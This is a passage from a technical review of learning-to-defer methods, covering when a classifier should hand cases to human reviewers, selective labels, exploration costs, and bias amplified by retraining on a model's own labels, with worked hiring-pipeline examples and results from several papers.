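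The prior gave a score of 1 − s to the reviewer who matched a point's colour, s to the other reviewer and 0.1 to the classifier. With s = 0.4, one run of Strict-Matching reached an accuracy of 0.92, with 0.99 on blue points and 0.85 on orange ones. The classifier took over about 80% of the orange points, and the matching reviewer kept the rest. Without a prior, when everyone had equal scores, accuracy was 0.60, no better than choosing between the two reviewers at random, which gives (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60.

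When s = 0.4 and the scores are scaled to add up to 1, the matching reviewer has 0.6/1.1 = 0.545 of the weight, enough to outvote all the others combined. A pipeline that aggregates answers this way would start with almost perfect labels, although the paper describes s = 0.4 as a fairly weak prior.

Smooth-Matching did worse, with a best overall accuracy of about 0.75. Keswani and colleagues think mixing in the prior slows learning by making each update to the deferrer smaller.

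### The tweet experiment

The larger experiment used about 25,000 tweets in African-American English (AAE) and standard English, which the paper calls non-AAE. Each tweet had a known label of offensive or not offensive. Of the 40 simulated reviewers, 30 specialised in non-AAE tweets, with accuracies on those tweets spread evenly from about 0.61 to 1, and were 0.3 less accurate on AAE tweets. The other ten specialised in AAE tweets, with accuracies from 0.64 to 1, and were 0.3 less accurate on non-AAE tweets. A committee of five reviewers, drawn according to the deferrer's weights, labelled each test tweet by majority vote.

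The prior gave a score of 1 to a few randomly chosen specialists in each dialect and 0 to everyone else. The paper reports that Strict-Matching with two specialists per dialect had an accuracy of 0.72 on non-AAE posts and 0.88 on AAE posts, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for randomly chosen committees.

The dialect names appear to be swapped. Under the stated design, the average reviewer is right on 0.75 × 0.807 + 0.25 × 0.52 = 73.5% of non-AAE posts and 0.75 × 0.507 + 0.25 × 0.82 = 58.5% of AAE posts. A majority of five random reviewers would then be right on about 88% of non-AAE posts and 66% of AAE posts. The printed figures are nearly the same, but with the dialects reversed. The paper also gives the share of AAE posts as 64%, but Keswani and colleagues put it at about 36% in 2021 for what appears to be the same dataset. Using 36% as the AAE share and reversing the names gives an overall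 accuracy of 0.36 × 0.66 + 0.64 × 0.87 = 0.79, which matches the printed total.

The table shows the results with the names corrected. The last row is a calculation from the reviewer design, not a result from the paper.

| Method | AAE posts | Non-AAE posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random committee | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Strict-Matching, two specialists per dialect | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
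| Smooth-Matching, two specialists per dialect | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Following the prior exactly, no training | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

With the corrected names, the results fit the theory. The pipeline is less accurate on AAE posts, which most of the reviewers judge badly, and the prior helps. But a prior that named two specialists raised accuracy on AAE posts by only about 0.02, from about 0.70 with no prior, which is less than the reported spread of 0.05 across repetitions. The gap between dialects narrowed further as the prior named more specialists, especially with Strict-Matching.

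The last row is more troubling. If the pipeline had sent every post to the two specialists that the prior named for its dialect, accuracy would have been almost equal for the two groups. Training raised accuracy on non-AAE posts and lowered it on AAE posts, so the agreement rule did not preserve the fairness that the prior had supplied. The deferrer may have sent some AAE posts to the wrong specialists because it had to infer the dialect from a summary of the text. Some of the loss may also have come from automation, because training penalised the use of reviewers but not the use of the classifier.

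### How far the remedy can be trusted

A closed pipeline with a prior uses it in place of ground-truth labels, so the pipeline is no more reliable than the prior's source. Keswani and colleagues suggest basing the prior on demographic surveys, records of employees' fields or, where neither exists, a small set of posts that someone labels by hand. In the last case, a reviewer's score for a new post depends on how closely the post resembles the hand-labelled posts that the reviewer judged correctly. This is sensible, but whoever labels those posts is supplying ground truth from outside the loop.

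A prior also has to concern the right characteristic. The hiring company can match data engineers to data jobs, but this doesn't help applicants with career breaks if the engineers share a prejudice against them. Every engineer would get a high score on those applications, and their prejudiced decisions would become the labels.

The experiments never tested a misleading prior. In the cluster task, s ranged from 0 to 0.5, so the worst prior was uninformative. At s = 0.6, the mismatched reviewer would have 0.545 of the starting weight and would win every weighted vote, despite being right only 20% of the time. In the tweet task, the reviewers in the prior always came from the appropriate group. This prior was right on average, though a few of those reviewers were poor choices. The weakest AAE specialist was right on 64% of AAE posts, while the strongest non-AAE specialist was right on 70%.

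Neither experiment used real reviewers. The best available comparison comes from 2021, when Keswani and colleagues paid 170 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 1,471 of the tweets. Of these workers, 92 were more accurate on non-AAE posts, by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and 75 were more accurate on AAE posts, by an average of 7.1. The simulation assumed a 30-point difference and a three-to-one split. With workers like these, random assignment would do much less harm to either dialect, and matching by dialect would help much less.

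The workers did differ a lot as individuals, with accuracies ranging from 38% to 98% and averaging 77%. A survey about dialect would not reveal most of that variation, and learning it from past answers is slow. Even with correct labels to train on, the 2021 method needed committees of about 60 to match or beat the classifier alone.

### When reviewers join and leave

Reviewers take leave, change jobs and work in shifts. A prior makes it easy to add a reviewer, because the newcomer can start with a weight based on dSim, which training can then adjust. Removing a reviewer is harder. Keswani and colleagues point out that the deferrer learned its other weights with the departed reviewer present, so deleting that reviewer's weight can disrupt the rest. Larger committees help if other members have the same expertise.

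In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (May 2026), each case comes with a list of the available reviewers, who can change from one case to the next. The system keeps a score for each possible answer and each reviewer, and chooses the available option with the highest score. It ignores absent reviewers' scores both in making that choice and in computing the round's training loss, so a reviewer can leave and return without affecting the others.

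The system learns only whether the option it chose was correct. If the classifier answers wrongly and there are more than two possible answers, the system doesn't learn which one was right. If it defers to one reviewer, it learns nothing about the others. It therefore has to try options that look inferior, or it would never detect that they had improved. At case t it chooses at random with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half. This probability is one in ten at the thousandth case and one in a hundred at the millionth. The random choice can be a reviewer or an answer, so the hiring company would reject some applicants at random.

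The main theorem bounds the system's regret, the extra loss it incurs compared with the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Over T cases, expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3). If the number of cases increases eightfold, the bound on total regret increases fourfold, so the bound per case halves. The proof assumes that scores are linear in the features and, roughly, that a single rule of this kind is good enough for every round. A tighter bound, √T, requires one option to be almost certainly the best in every round, which the paper does not claim for its test data.

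The tests with changing teams used simulated reviewers. On 100,000 news stories in four categories, three reviewers came and went at random while their areas of expertise shifted, and the system still sent most deferred stories to someone who knew the category. Another test used three reviewers who were always available and whose expertise did not change. Their labels were people's real answers about images, with noise added so that each reviewer was right about 44% of the time. The system's accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 61.5% for a rule that deferred to a random reviewer when the classifier's confidence was low.

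This method assumes that the system learns after every case whether the option it chose was correct. A closed pipeline can't provide that information. If the system instead checked its choices against the stored label, deferring to one reviewer would never appear to fail, because the label would be that reviewer's own answer. The system would then learn to prefer whichever reviewer was cheapest.

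Two methods from 2025 handle new reviewers by testing them on a small sample. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* uses a newcomer's answers on a few examples to predict which other cases that person would get right. In its most demanding test, with ten categories of image, it learned from 20 examples per reviewer. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, the model narrows each case to a set of plausible answers, and the case goes to the reviewer whose test results suggest the best chance of telling those answers apart. This cut the number of reviewer labels needed by up to 91.3%. Both methods need correct answers for the test sample but not for later cases. That is a smaller demand on a closed pipeline, and the hiring company might meet it by asking a panel to agree on 20 old applications.

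### Correcting a reviewer's answers

So far, the pipeline has used each reviewer's answer as given or counted it as a vote. An inaccurate reviewer can still be useful if the errors are predictable. Suppose a forecaster's predictions are on average 2 degrees too high, and the remaining random error has a mean square of 1. The forecaster's mean squared error is then 2² + 1 = 5. If the model's is 3 and asking the forecaster adds a penalty of 0.5, asking isn't worthwhile. Subtracting 2 from every forecast reduces the forecaster's mean squared error to 1, so asking gives a total of 1.5, half the model's 3.

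*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn such corrections while also learning whom to ask. If h is the model's prediction and M is the forecaster's, the final prediction is M plus a correction that depends on the difference M − h. The correction is a polynomial, cubic in the experiments, so it can shift a forecast, rescale it or treat large disagreements differently from small ones. The system fixes the polynomial before it sees the answer.

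A forecaster looks worse than they are until the system has learned the right correction for them. If the system stops asking too early, it never collects the answers it needs to learn that correction. Montreuil and colleagues therefore bound the total error that unfinished corrections can cause, and judge each forecaster favorably while the uncertainty is large. For a new forecaster, the system starts with a mixture that includes a correction learned from everyone, and gives more weight to an individual correction if that proves better. Under assumptions about how errors depend on the features, regret grows roughly as √T log T.

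On four data streams, three of them weather or temperature records, the method had a lower total cost than seven methods that used answers unchanged. For the records from Jena, Germany, its cost was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best of the seven. When the fee for deferring rose fiftyfold, the share of cases it deferred fell from 96% to 0.1%. The forecasters in these tests were computer models and simulated sensors, so the results don't show whether people's errors are stable enough to correct.

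The method assumes that the true outcome becomes known after every round, whether or not the system asked for help. That is reasonable for forecasting tomorrow's temperature but not for hiring, where the company never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

In a yes-or-no task, the equivalent correction is to reverse a reviewer's answers. The reviewer in the cluster experiment who was right on 20% of blue points would be right on 80% if the pipeline reversed those answers. But a closed pipeline can't determine when to do this, because all the patterns of agreement would stay the same if every reviewer's answers were reversed.

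### When agreement can stand in for truth

Agreement can reveal more than the update rule in Claim 2.3 extracts from it. Suppose three reviewers answer the same yes-or-no cases, each is equally accurate on both kinds of case, and their errors are independent. Write pᵢ for reviewer i's accuracy and bᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1 for that reviewer's advantage over guessing. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, and their rate of agreement Aᵢⱼ satisfies

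$$2A_{ij}-1=b_i\,b_j\qquad\text{so}\qquad b_1^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

If the first two reviewers agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The first reviewer's accuracy is therefore 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.8 for the second and 0.7 for the third, without anyone having to supply a correct answer.

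Each condition matters. With only two reviewers, an agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 0.98 and 0.75. With three, the agreement rates above also fit accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so estimating accuracy requires assuming that the reviewers are mostly better than chance. And if two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are.

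This suggests that the pipeline in the example behind Claim 2.3 could identify the reviewers who are competent on group 0, provided there are at least two, by giving every reviewer the same cases. Two competent reviewers would agree on every case in the group, while any pair that included a guesser would agree half the time. The pipeline in the claim can't make this comparison because it asks only one reviewer per case.

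Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, trained a deferral system on agreement alone. They designed it for medical images, where a definitive diagnosis often doesn't exist and the only labels are doctors' opinions. They too note that one fallible label per example is generally not enough to identify the truth. An existing method, CROWDLAB, combines several people's labels with a classifier's predictions into one consensus label and scores its quality. The system discards examples that score 0.5 or less and trains on the rest as if the consensus were correct. Once trained, it can let the model decide, defer to a particular reviewer, or combine the model's answer with a particular reviewer's.

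The tests included three image datasets labelled by real annotators. Zhang and colleagues' system beat the best of five alternatives by 1.0 to 2.8 percentage points in accuracy averaged over different levels of coverage. On one dataset with simulated reviewers, the margin was 7.7 points. Training required no correct answers, but the researchers needed them to measure the results.

The conditions in these tests favoured consensus. Most of the real annotators were between 80% and 94% accurate, and one reached 99%. Each image had labels from several people, and the system trained once on a fixed collection. In a closed pipeline, only the cases that the deferrer sent to a committee would have several answers, and the consensus would feed into the next round of training.

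The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, even for ordinary crowdworkers. Keswani and colleagues collected about ten answers for each tweet from workers who were right 77% of the time on average. If nine such workers erred independently, their majority would be right about 96% of the time, but the actual majority was right about 87% of the time. Either many workers made the same mistakes on the same tweets, or the reference labels differed systematically from the crowd's judgement. A pipeline that has only the workers' answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

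## What can the model learn when only deferred cases are labelled?

Even if the hiring company's reviewers never made mistakes, their labels would cover only the deferred cases. When the pipeline accepts the classifier's answer, nobody finds out whether it was right. The deferral rule therefore determines which cases the pipeline can learn from.

Selective labels also arise where an outcome is seen only after a favourable decision. A bank sees whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and a court sees whether a defendant reoffends only if it grants bail. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that the mistakes of a fixed threshold can then persist. If a bank's first rule refuses a group whose members would repay often enough to make lending profitable, continuing to refuse them can still look like the best policy on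 the bank's data. Collecting more data under the same rule doesn't help, because the bank still never sees whether that group would repay. In a deferral pipeline, the unlabelled cases are the ones the model handles itself.

### The early-optimism trap

Suppose a wrong decision costs the company 1, a review costs 0.2, and reviewers have time to spare. Deferring is then worthwhile when the classifier's chance of being right is below 80%. The classifier is right on 60% of the applications where it reports medium confidence, so the pipeline should defer all of them. But the pipeline has to estimate that rate from reviewed cases. It sends the first three of these applications to reviewers, and after that it defers only while the classifier's average accuracy on reviewed cases is below 80%.

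The classifier is right in all three reviews with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. In that case the average is 100%, so deferral stops and no new labels arrive that could lower it. The classifier keeps deciding these applications and gets 40% of them wrong. Deferral can also stop later, for example if two of the first three answers are right and so are the next two, which brings the average to 80%. Overall, the chance that deferral stops at some point is about 41%.

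An underestimate of the classifier's accuracy corrects itself. If the classifier were right 90% of the time but got its first three cases wrong, the pipeline would keep deferring, and the new labels would raise the estimate. The company would pay for some unnecessary reviews before the deferrals stopped.

### Deferring on a pessimistic estimate

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, designed an algorithm called KL-PBD to avoid this trap. In their set-up, a language model answers each incoming question and attaches one of K confidence levels. The system accepts the answer or puts the question in a queue for experts, who are always right. Feedback is selective, because only deferred questions get a label, and delayed, because the label arrives only after an expert has dealt with the question. The cost of a single round is

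$$c_{\text{hold}}\,b+\begin{cases}c_{\text{exp}} & \text{if the system defers}\\ c_e & \text{if it accepts a wrong answer}\\ 0 & \text{if it accepts a right answer}\end{cases}$$

Here b is the number of questions waiting. The three penalties are for keeping a question waiting for one round, for a review and for a wrong answer. The system also incurs a penalty at the end for the time it takes to clear the queue.

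If the system knew the model's true accuracy hⱼ at each confidence level j, the best policy would be to defer exactly when

$$c_e(1-h_j)>M_t(b)$$

The left side is the expected cost of accepting the answer. The right side is the marginal cost of deferral, which is the review fee plus the expected rise in later costs from adding one question to a queue of length b. In the main experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review 0.25 and a round of waiting 0.03, and the experts had a 0.35 chance of finishing a question in each round. Deferring the last question when no others are waiting costs 0.25 plus an expected 0.056 for waiting, so the system should defer it only if the model's accuracy is below 69.4%. The threshold is never higher than this, and it falls as the queue grows.

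KL-PBD has to learn the accuracies from completed reviews. It replaces each one with a lower confidence bound, roughly the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. If N reviews found the model right in a share ĥ of cases, the bound is

$$\underline h=\min\{q\le\hat h:\;N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h,q)\le\log T+\log\log T\}$$

where T is the total number of rounds. The relative entropy kl(ĥ, q) = ĥ log(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) log((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q)) measures how poorly a true accuracy of q would explain the observed share. A level without reviews has a bound of zero. The algorithm then follows the best policy for a model whose accuracies equal these bounds.

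When reviewers have found the model right every time, kl(1, q) is log(1/q), so the bound is exp(−(log T + log log T)/N). For 50,000 queries, the bound takes the following values.

| Reviews, all finding the model right | Simple average | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Three reviews in which the classifier was right by luck would no longer mislead the hiring company. The bound would pass 80% only after 60 correct answers in a row, and a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would have about a one in 20 trillion chance of achieving that.

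This caution costs money when the model is good. At a true accuracy of 90%, the bound takes about 360 reviews to reach 80%. Each review costs 0.2 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.1, wasting about 36 in total. At an accuracy of 82%, each review wastes only 0.02, but the bound needs about 10,300 reviews, so the total waste is about 206. Levels just above the threshold are therefore expensive to learn about, although a level extremely close to it costs little because deferring and not deferring are nearly equally good.

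Saketos and colleagues measure regret against a policy that knows every hⱼ. Let γ be the smallest nonzero distance between any level's accuracy and any threshold that this policy uses. They prove that

$$R_T=O\!\left(\frac{K\log T}{\gamma}\right)\quad\text{and, whatever the distance,}\quad R_T=\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{KT}\right)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Under the second bound, four times as many queries produce about twice the total regret, so the regret per query halves. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. If an algorithm performs well on every possible set of accuracies, then each level whose accuracy h lies above the long-run threshold τ must eventually add at least

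$$c_e\,\frac{h-\tau}{\mathrm{kl}(h,\tau)}\,\log T$$

to its regret. For the level with 90% accuracy and a threshold of 80%, this is about 30 at 50,000 queries, not far below the 36 worked out above.

As a side effect, pessimism can make KL-PBD accept an answer that it should defer, which complicates the proof. If the model looks unreliable at every level, later questions seem to need the experts more, so a place in the queue seems more valuable.

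### Tests on mathematics and medical questions

The experiments used three collections of questions with known answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical entrance examinations). Small Qwen language models from Alibaba answered each question 20 times. The system took the most common answer, and the share of attempts that agreed with it determined which of 21 confidence levels it received. The answer keys were used in place of expert answers. The table gives the average regret over 100 runs of 100,000 queries, where one unit is the loss from one wrong answer.

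| Dataset and model | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Simple average | Score taken as accuracy | Fixed queue limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 477 |
| NuminaMath, Qwen3-4B | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 195 |
| MedMCQA, Qwen3-4B | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 4,350 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 186 |
| NuminaMath, Qwen3-0.6B | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 1,040 |
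| MedMCQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 4,070 |

The simple-average method is KL-PBD with the observed average in place of the lower bound, so comparing the two isolates the value of pessimism. Its results depended heavily on luck. With a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on NuminaMath, regret ranged from 11 in the best run to 10,658 in the worst, and the share of questions deferred ranged from 15% to 31%. In all nine model-dataset pairings, runs that deferred less had much higher regret (correlations between −0.85 and −0.95), which is the pattern the trap would produce.

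Two other methods did not learn about accuracy. Both treated the share of attempts that agreed as the chance that the answer was right, so 70% agreement meant a 70% chance. One of them also set a fixed maximum queue length for each level. Both did well where agreement was a good guide to accuracy, and both beat KL-PBD on NuminaMath with the larger model, even after 200,000 queries. They failed badly on MedMCQA, where agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. A third method, which adjusted its queue limits by trial and error, had regrets between 306 and 3,007 and never beat KL-PBD.

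KL-PBD+ did best in all six tests. It replaces log T + log log T with log(O/N), where O is the number of questions that have arrived at a level and N is the number reviewed. While experts review everything, the new term is zero and the bound equals the average. Once the system starts accepting answers, O grows while N stays fixed, so the bound falls until the system defers another question. After three lucky reviews in the hiring example, this rule would accept the fourth and fifth applications and defer the sixth. The theorems above apply to the original KL-PBD, so the evidence for KL-PBD+ is mainly experimental.

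The problem in these results is easier than the hiring company's. The language model never changed, so the system only had to learn 21 accuracies. A closed pipeline retrains its classifier, which makes reviews of the old version weaker evidence about the new one. Average accuracy can also hide variation within a confidence level. A classifier could be right on 95% of its high-confidence applications but wrong about nearly everyone with a long career break, and the bound for that level would still be above 80%.

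### Learning the classifier from the same labels

In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025), the system starts with no labelled cases and has to build its classifier from the expert's answers. It represents each question as a point in space. The cautious version answers a question only if its point lies inside the region spanned by the points of earlier questions that all received the same answer from the expert.

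Suppose applicants are judged on a single dimension, a test score, and the expert has answered "invite" for scores of 62 and 80. If the scores for which "invite" is correct form one unbroken range, an applicant with 71 should be invited too, while an applicant with 55 has to go to the expert. After n cases with the same correct answer, the chance that the next one sets a new highest or lowest score is 2/(n + 1), so the expert would see about 19 of the first 10,000 such cases. The early-optimism trap can't occur, because the system never accepts a wrong answer.

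That guarantee requires each answer's region to be convex, meaning that it contains every straight line between two of its points. The number of labels needed to fill the regions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the language models in the tests produced points with up to 4,096 dimensions. Réveillard and colleagues therefore added a version that also guesses when a point is much closer to one region than to any other. On questions from the website Quora, in 1,103 groups that each share one answer, this version had lower regret than three alternatives. They chose the setting that controls how readily it guesses by comparing results afterwards, which a live system can't do. A wrong guess produces no label, so this version can repeat its mistakes.

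*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) sets a limit on the error rate instead of a penalty for each error. Its example is a hospital that must decide which patients to test for a disease and which to classify from symptoms alone. The algorithm tests everyone whose estimated risk is close enough to 50%. This range starts wide, to allow for estimation error, and narrows as results accumulate. With high probability, the share of misclassified patients never exceeds the chosen limit, and the number of tests beyond those needed if the true risks were known grows only as √T. In simulations, the error rate began far below the limit and rose towards it without crossing it.

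The algorithm never tests clearly healthy or clearly sick patients just to check its predictions. It doesn't need to because Baharav and colleagues assume that one logistic formula links symptoms to risk for everyone, so tests on ambiguous patients also inform its predictions for the others. If some group fell ill with unusual symptoms, the formula could rate its members as clearly healthy, and the hospital would have no test results to contradict it.

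### Reviewing some cases at random

In random exploration, the pipeline sends a reviewer a small share p of the cases it would have accepted, whatever the model's confidence. The algorithm in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) starts with a list of candidate rules, each of which answers some cases and abstains on others. It drops a candidate whenever a review shows that the candidate would have answered wrongly.

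Random reviews at rate p add at most about pT reviews over T cases, and a faulty candidate makes about 1/p mistakes before a review exposes it. With 10,000 cases, a 1% rate means 100 extra reviews and about 100 mistakes, while a 10% rate means 1,000 extra reviews and about ten mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the product of extra reviews and mistakes must grow at least in proportion to T, so a company can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

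In the hiring example, a 1% random review rate would end the trap, but slowly. After three lucky reviews, it would take an expected four to seven random reviews to bring the average below 80%. Meanwhile, the classifier would decide 400 to 700 applications and get 160 to 280 of them wrong.

Gangrade and colleagues tested a version of the method with 600 candidates on images and gas sensor readings. Over 500 cases, its combinations of mistakes and abstentions came close to the best any candidate could have achieved with every label available. Their theory assumes that at least one candidate never makes a mistake. That was untrue in these tests, so they had to allow each candidate a small error rate before dropping it. They call random exploration "somewhat unsatisfying" and expect methods that take the case into account to do better.

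A deferral system can estimate how much a label would improve later decisions. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, show that even a generous estimate of how much a review helps with the current post leaves out this benefit, so they keep a separate queue for posts whose labels the classifier needs.

### When people can refuse a labelling request

Asking for a label doesn't guarantee getting one. A doctor may decline to order a biopsy that an algorithm requests, and a fraud investigator may decide that a claim isn't worth a visit. *SEL-BALD*, a paper by Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, sets the cost of each request at 1, for the time someone spends considering it, and adds 5 for the label if that person agrees.

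The starting point is BALD, an active-learning method that looks for cases on which plausible versions of the model confidently disagree, because a label would rule some of those versions out. This wastes money if people usually refuse to label such cases. A natural correction is to multiply the expected information from a label by the estimated chance of getting it. A case with expected information of 0.6 and a 10% chance of being labelled then scores 0.06, below a case with expected information of 0.3 and an 80% chance, which scores 0.24.

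This correction creates a second version of the early-optimism trap. If the system wrongly estimates that people will refuse to label a certain kind of case, it stops requesting labels for such cases and never collects the answers that would correct the estimate. Gao and colleagues therefore add a term for how much a request would reveal about people's willingness to label, and use an optimistic estimate of that willingness where there is little evidence.

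The methods were tested on artificial data with a budget of 450 and simulated reviewers who refused every request in half of the feature space. Plain BALD spent 95% of its budget on having requests considered, obtained only four or five labels, and reached an accuracy of 0.55. Weighting by the estimated chance of agreement produced about 55 labels and an accuracy of 0.76. The optimistic version obtained fewer labels, about 42, but reached an accuracy of 0.99 because those labels came from a wider range of cases.

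Those accuracies leave out cases that reviewers would never agree to label. Gao and colleagues accept that the model could perform arbitrarily badly on these cases. A fraud team can ignore them if nobody will ever investigate them, but a deferral pipeline still has to decide them. If reviewers always decline a certain kind of application, no method of choosing requests will show how well the classifier handles it.

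### What exploration costs the people concerned

An exploratory review does little harm to a job applicant if reviewers are always right. The applicant gets a correct decision, perhaps a few days later, and those behind them in the queue may also wait longer. The burden is greater when the label comes from a biopsy or a fraud investigation. A healthy patient undergoes a procedure, or an honest customer has to answer an investigator's questions, partly so that the model can improve.

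When only approved cases get labels, exploration changes people's outcomes. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend decision rules with some randomness, so that a bank sometimes lends to people its model would refuse. Some of these borrowers will repay and benefit, while others will default and may end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. A court that released defendants at random would also put other people at risk. Two people with identical records could also receive different decisions, which is harder to defend than sending one of them to a reviewer.

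Pessimistic methods concentrate reviews on unusual cases, because those have the fewest labels. Halfway through a GSM8K run with the larger model, KL-PBD would still have deferred cases at some confidence levels with seven of the queue's eight places taken, and none of those levels had more than 20 labels. An unusual applicant would therefore wait more often than a typical one, but would also be less likely to get a decision from a classifier trained on few people like them. Random reviews spread the delay evenly and can also serve as an audit sample, but they include very few cases from a rare group. If 0.5% of 10,000 accepted applicants have long career breaks, a random review of 1% of the accepted applications would include an average of 0.5 such applicants.

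Avoiding exploration also harms the people the model is confidently wrong about. Kilbertus and colleagues give the example of a racist initial policy that rejects everyone from one demographic group, so no data about them ever accumulates. Gao and colleagues caution that their method may be unsuitable for organ transplants or predicting reoffending, because choosing whose case to label first can itself be unfair.

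An exploratory review can make a decision worse if the reviewer is less accurate than the classifier. If the classifier is right about 95% of a certain kind of application and the available reviewer about 85%, an exploratory review lowers the applicant's chance of a correct decision by ten percentage points. The company could let the classifier's answer stand unless a second reviewer also disagrees with it, but this would take more reviewing time.

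## How can retraining make the pipeline worse?

Retraining helps when new labels contain information the model did not already have. In a closed pipeline, earlier versions of the model may have shaped those labels. The pipeline may store the model's own answers as labels, reviewers may copy the model's suggestions, and an action that follows a prediction may change the outcome that later serves as the label. Each of these is a feedback loop, because the system's outputs change the data it next trains on.

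### The model's answers return as labels

If the hiring company receives 1,000 applications a month and coverage is 80%, the classifier decides about 800 and people decide the other 200. A pipeline that stores the classifier's answers as pseudo-labels adds both sets of answers to the training data. If the classifier wrongly rejects people with long career breaks, the next version learns from those rejections as if a person had made them.

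Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a simple version of this process. A developer trains the first model on human-labelled examples. In each later round, the developer adds m new examples labelled by humans and k labelled by the current model, then trains a new model on all the data collected so far.

Whether bias grows depends partly on what the model does when it is uncertain. Suppose a set of photographs shows women who work in hospitals, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that always picks the most likely label calls all of them nurses. It is right 67% of the time, the best possible accuracy, but it adds only "nurse" labels to the dataset. A model that labelled a random two thirds as nurses and the rest as doctors would be right only 56% of the time, but it would leave the proportions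 in the data unchanged.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias of a model's predictions differs from the bias of its training data by at most a small amount δ. The measure of bias could be the share of hospital workers that the model labels as nurses. They prove that, if δ does not grow as the dataset does, the predictions never differ from the original human labels by more than

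$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds of retraining follow. A short calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose the dataset has settled at a bias of b above the original. The model's labels then have a bias of at most b + δ, and new human labels have none, so in the worst case

$$b=\frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta)\quad\text{which gives}\quad b=\frac{k}{m}\,\delta\quad\text{and}\quad b+\delta=\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

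If a pipeline stores a label for every case, m/(m + k) is its deferral rate, and the limit is δ divided by that rate. If δ is 2 percentage points, the limit is 10 points at 80% coverage and 40 points at 95%, so the guarantee weakens as the pipeline automates more cases.

The theorem also assumes that the human-labelled examples are a random sample of all cases, but a deferrer selects the cases that the model finds hard. If no applications with long career breaks reach a reviewer, m is zero for that group, and human labels on other applications do not limit the bias against it. Sending a random 1% of the group's applications to reviewers would restore a limit, but a loose one of 100δ. The theorem measures bias relative to the human labels, so its limit does not cover a prejudice that most of the reviewers share.

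#### Three experiments on feedback

Taori and Hashimoto first ran the process on small synthetic images, half of them of dogs, starting with 50,000 images and adding 5,000 per round. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.3 percentage points when the model supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80%. Accuracy improved by 2.4% in the first case and 1.6% in the second, because the dataset had grown tenfold. A company that monitored only overall accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

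The second task was to describe who was doing what in a photograph. The researchers looked at activities, such as cooking, where people had labelled 60% to 80% of the subjects as female, or about 70% on average. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. With a δ of about 20 points and half of the new labels from people, the theorem's upper limit is 110%, so it doesn't constrain the result. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 95% of the time, even though people had labelled about 60% of its training images. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the figure was 97%. Most of the excess existed before any feedback, but retraining on the model's labels increased it. Predictions for activities with mostly male subjects also became more male.

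In the third experiment, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences and then trained partly on its own completions. Some runs drew each word at random from the more likely options, and others used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random draws and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the theorem's limit, which the researchers attribute to the method's lack of a calibration guarantee.

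Training the model for five times as long, until it had largely memorised its data, stabilised beam search. The final count of quotation marks fell to 0.8, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text, rose from 32 to 599. The hiring company would have little use for a classifier that was stable only because it had memorised old applications, and it would find it hard to defend inviting applicants at random to keep the proportions right.

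A simpler remedy is to let the classifier's answer decide the case but leave that answer out of the training data. The model then can't reinforce its own mistakes directly. It still learns only from the cases that reviewers see, so the selective labels problem remains.

### Reviewers who see the model's suggestion

A human label is less independent of the model if the reviewer saw the model's prediction first, because people tend to stay close to an initial suggestion, which psychologists call anchoring. If reviewers accept wrong suggestions, the model's errors enter the dataset as human labels, and removing pseudo-labels does not remove them.

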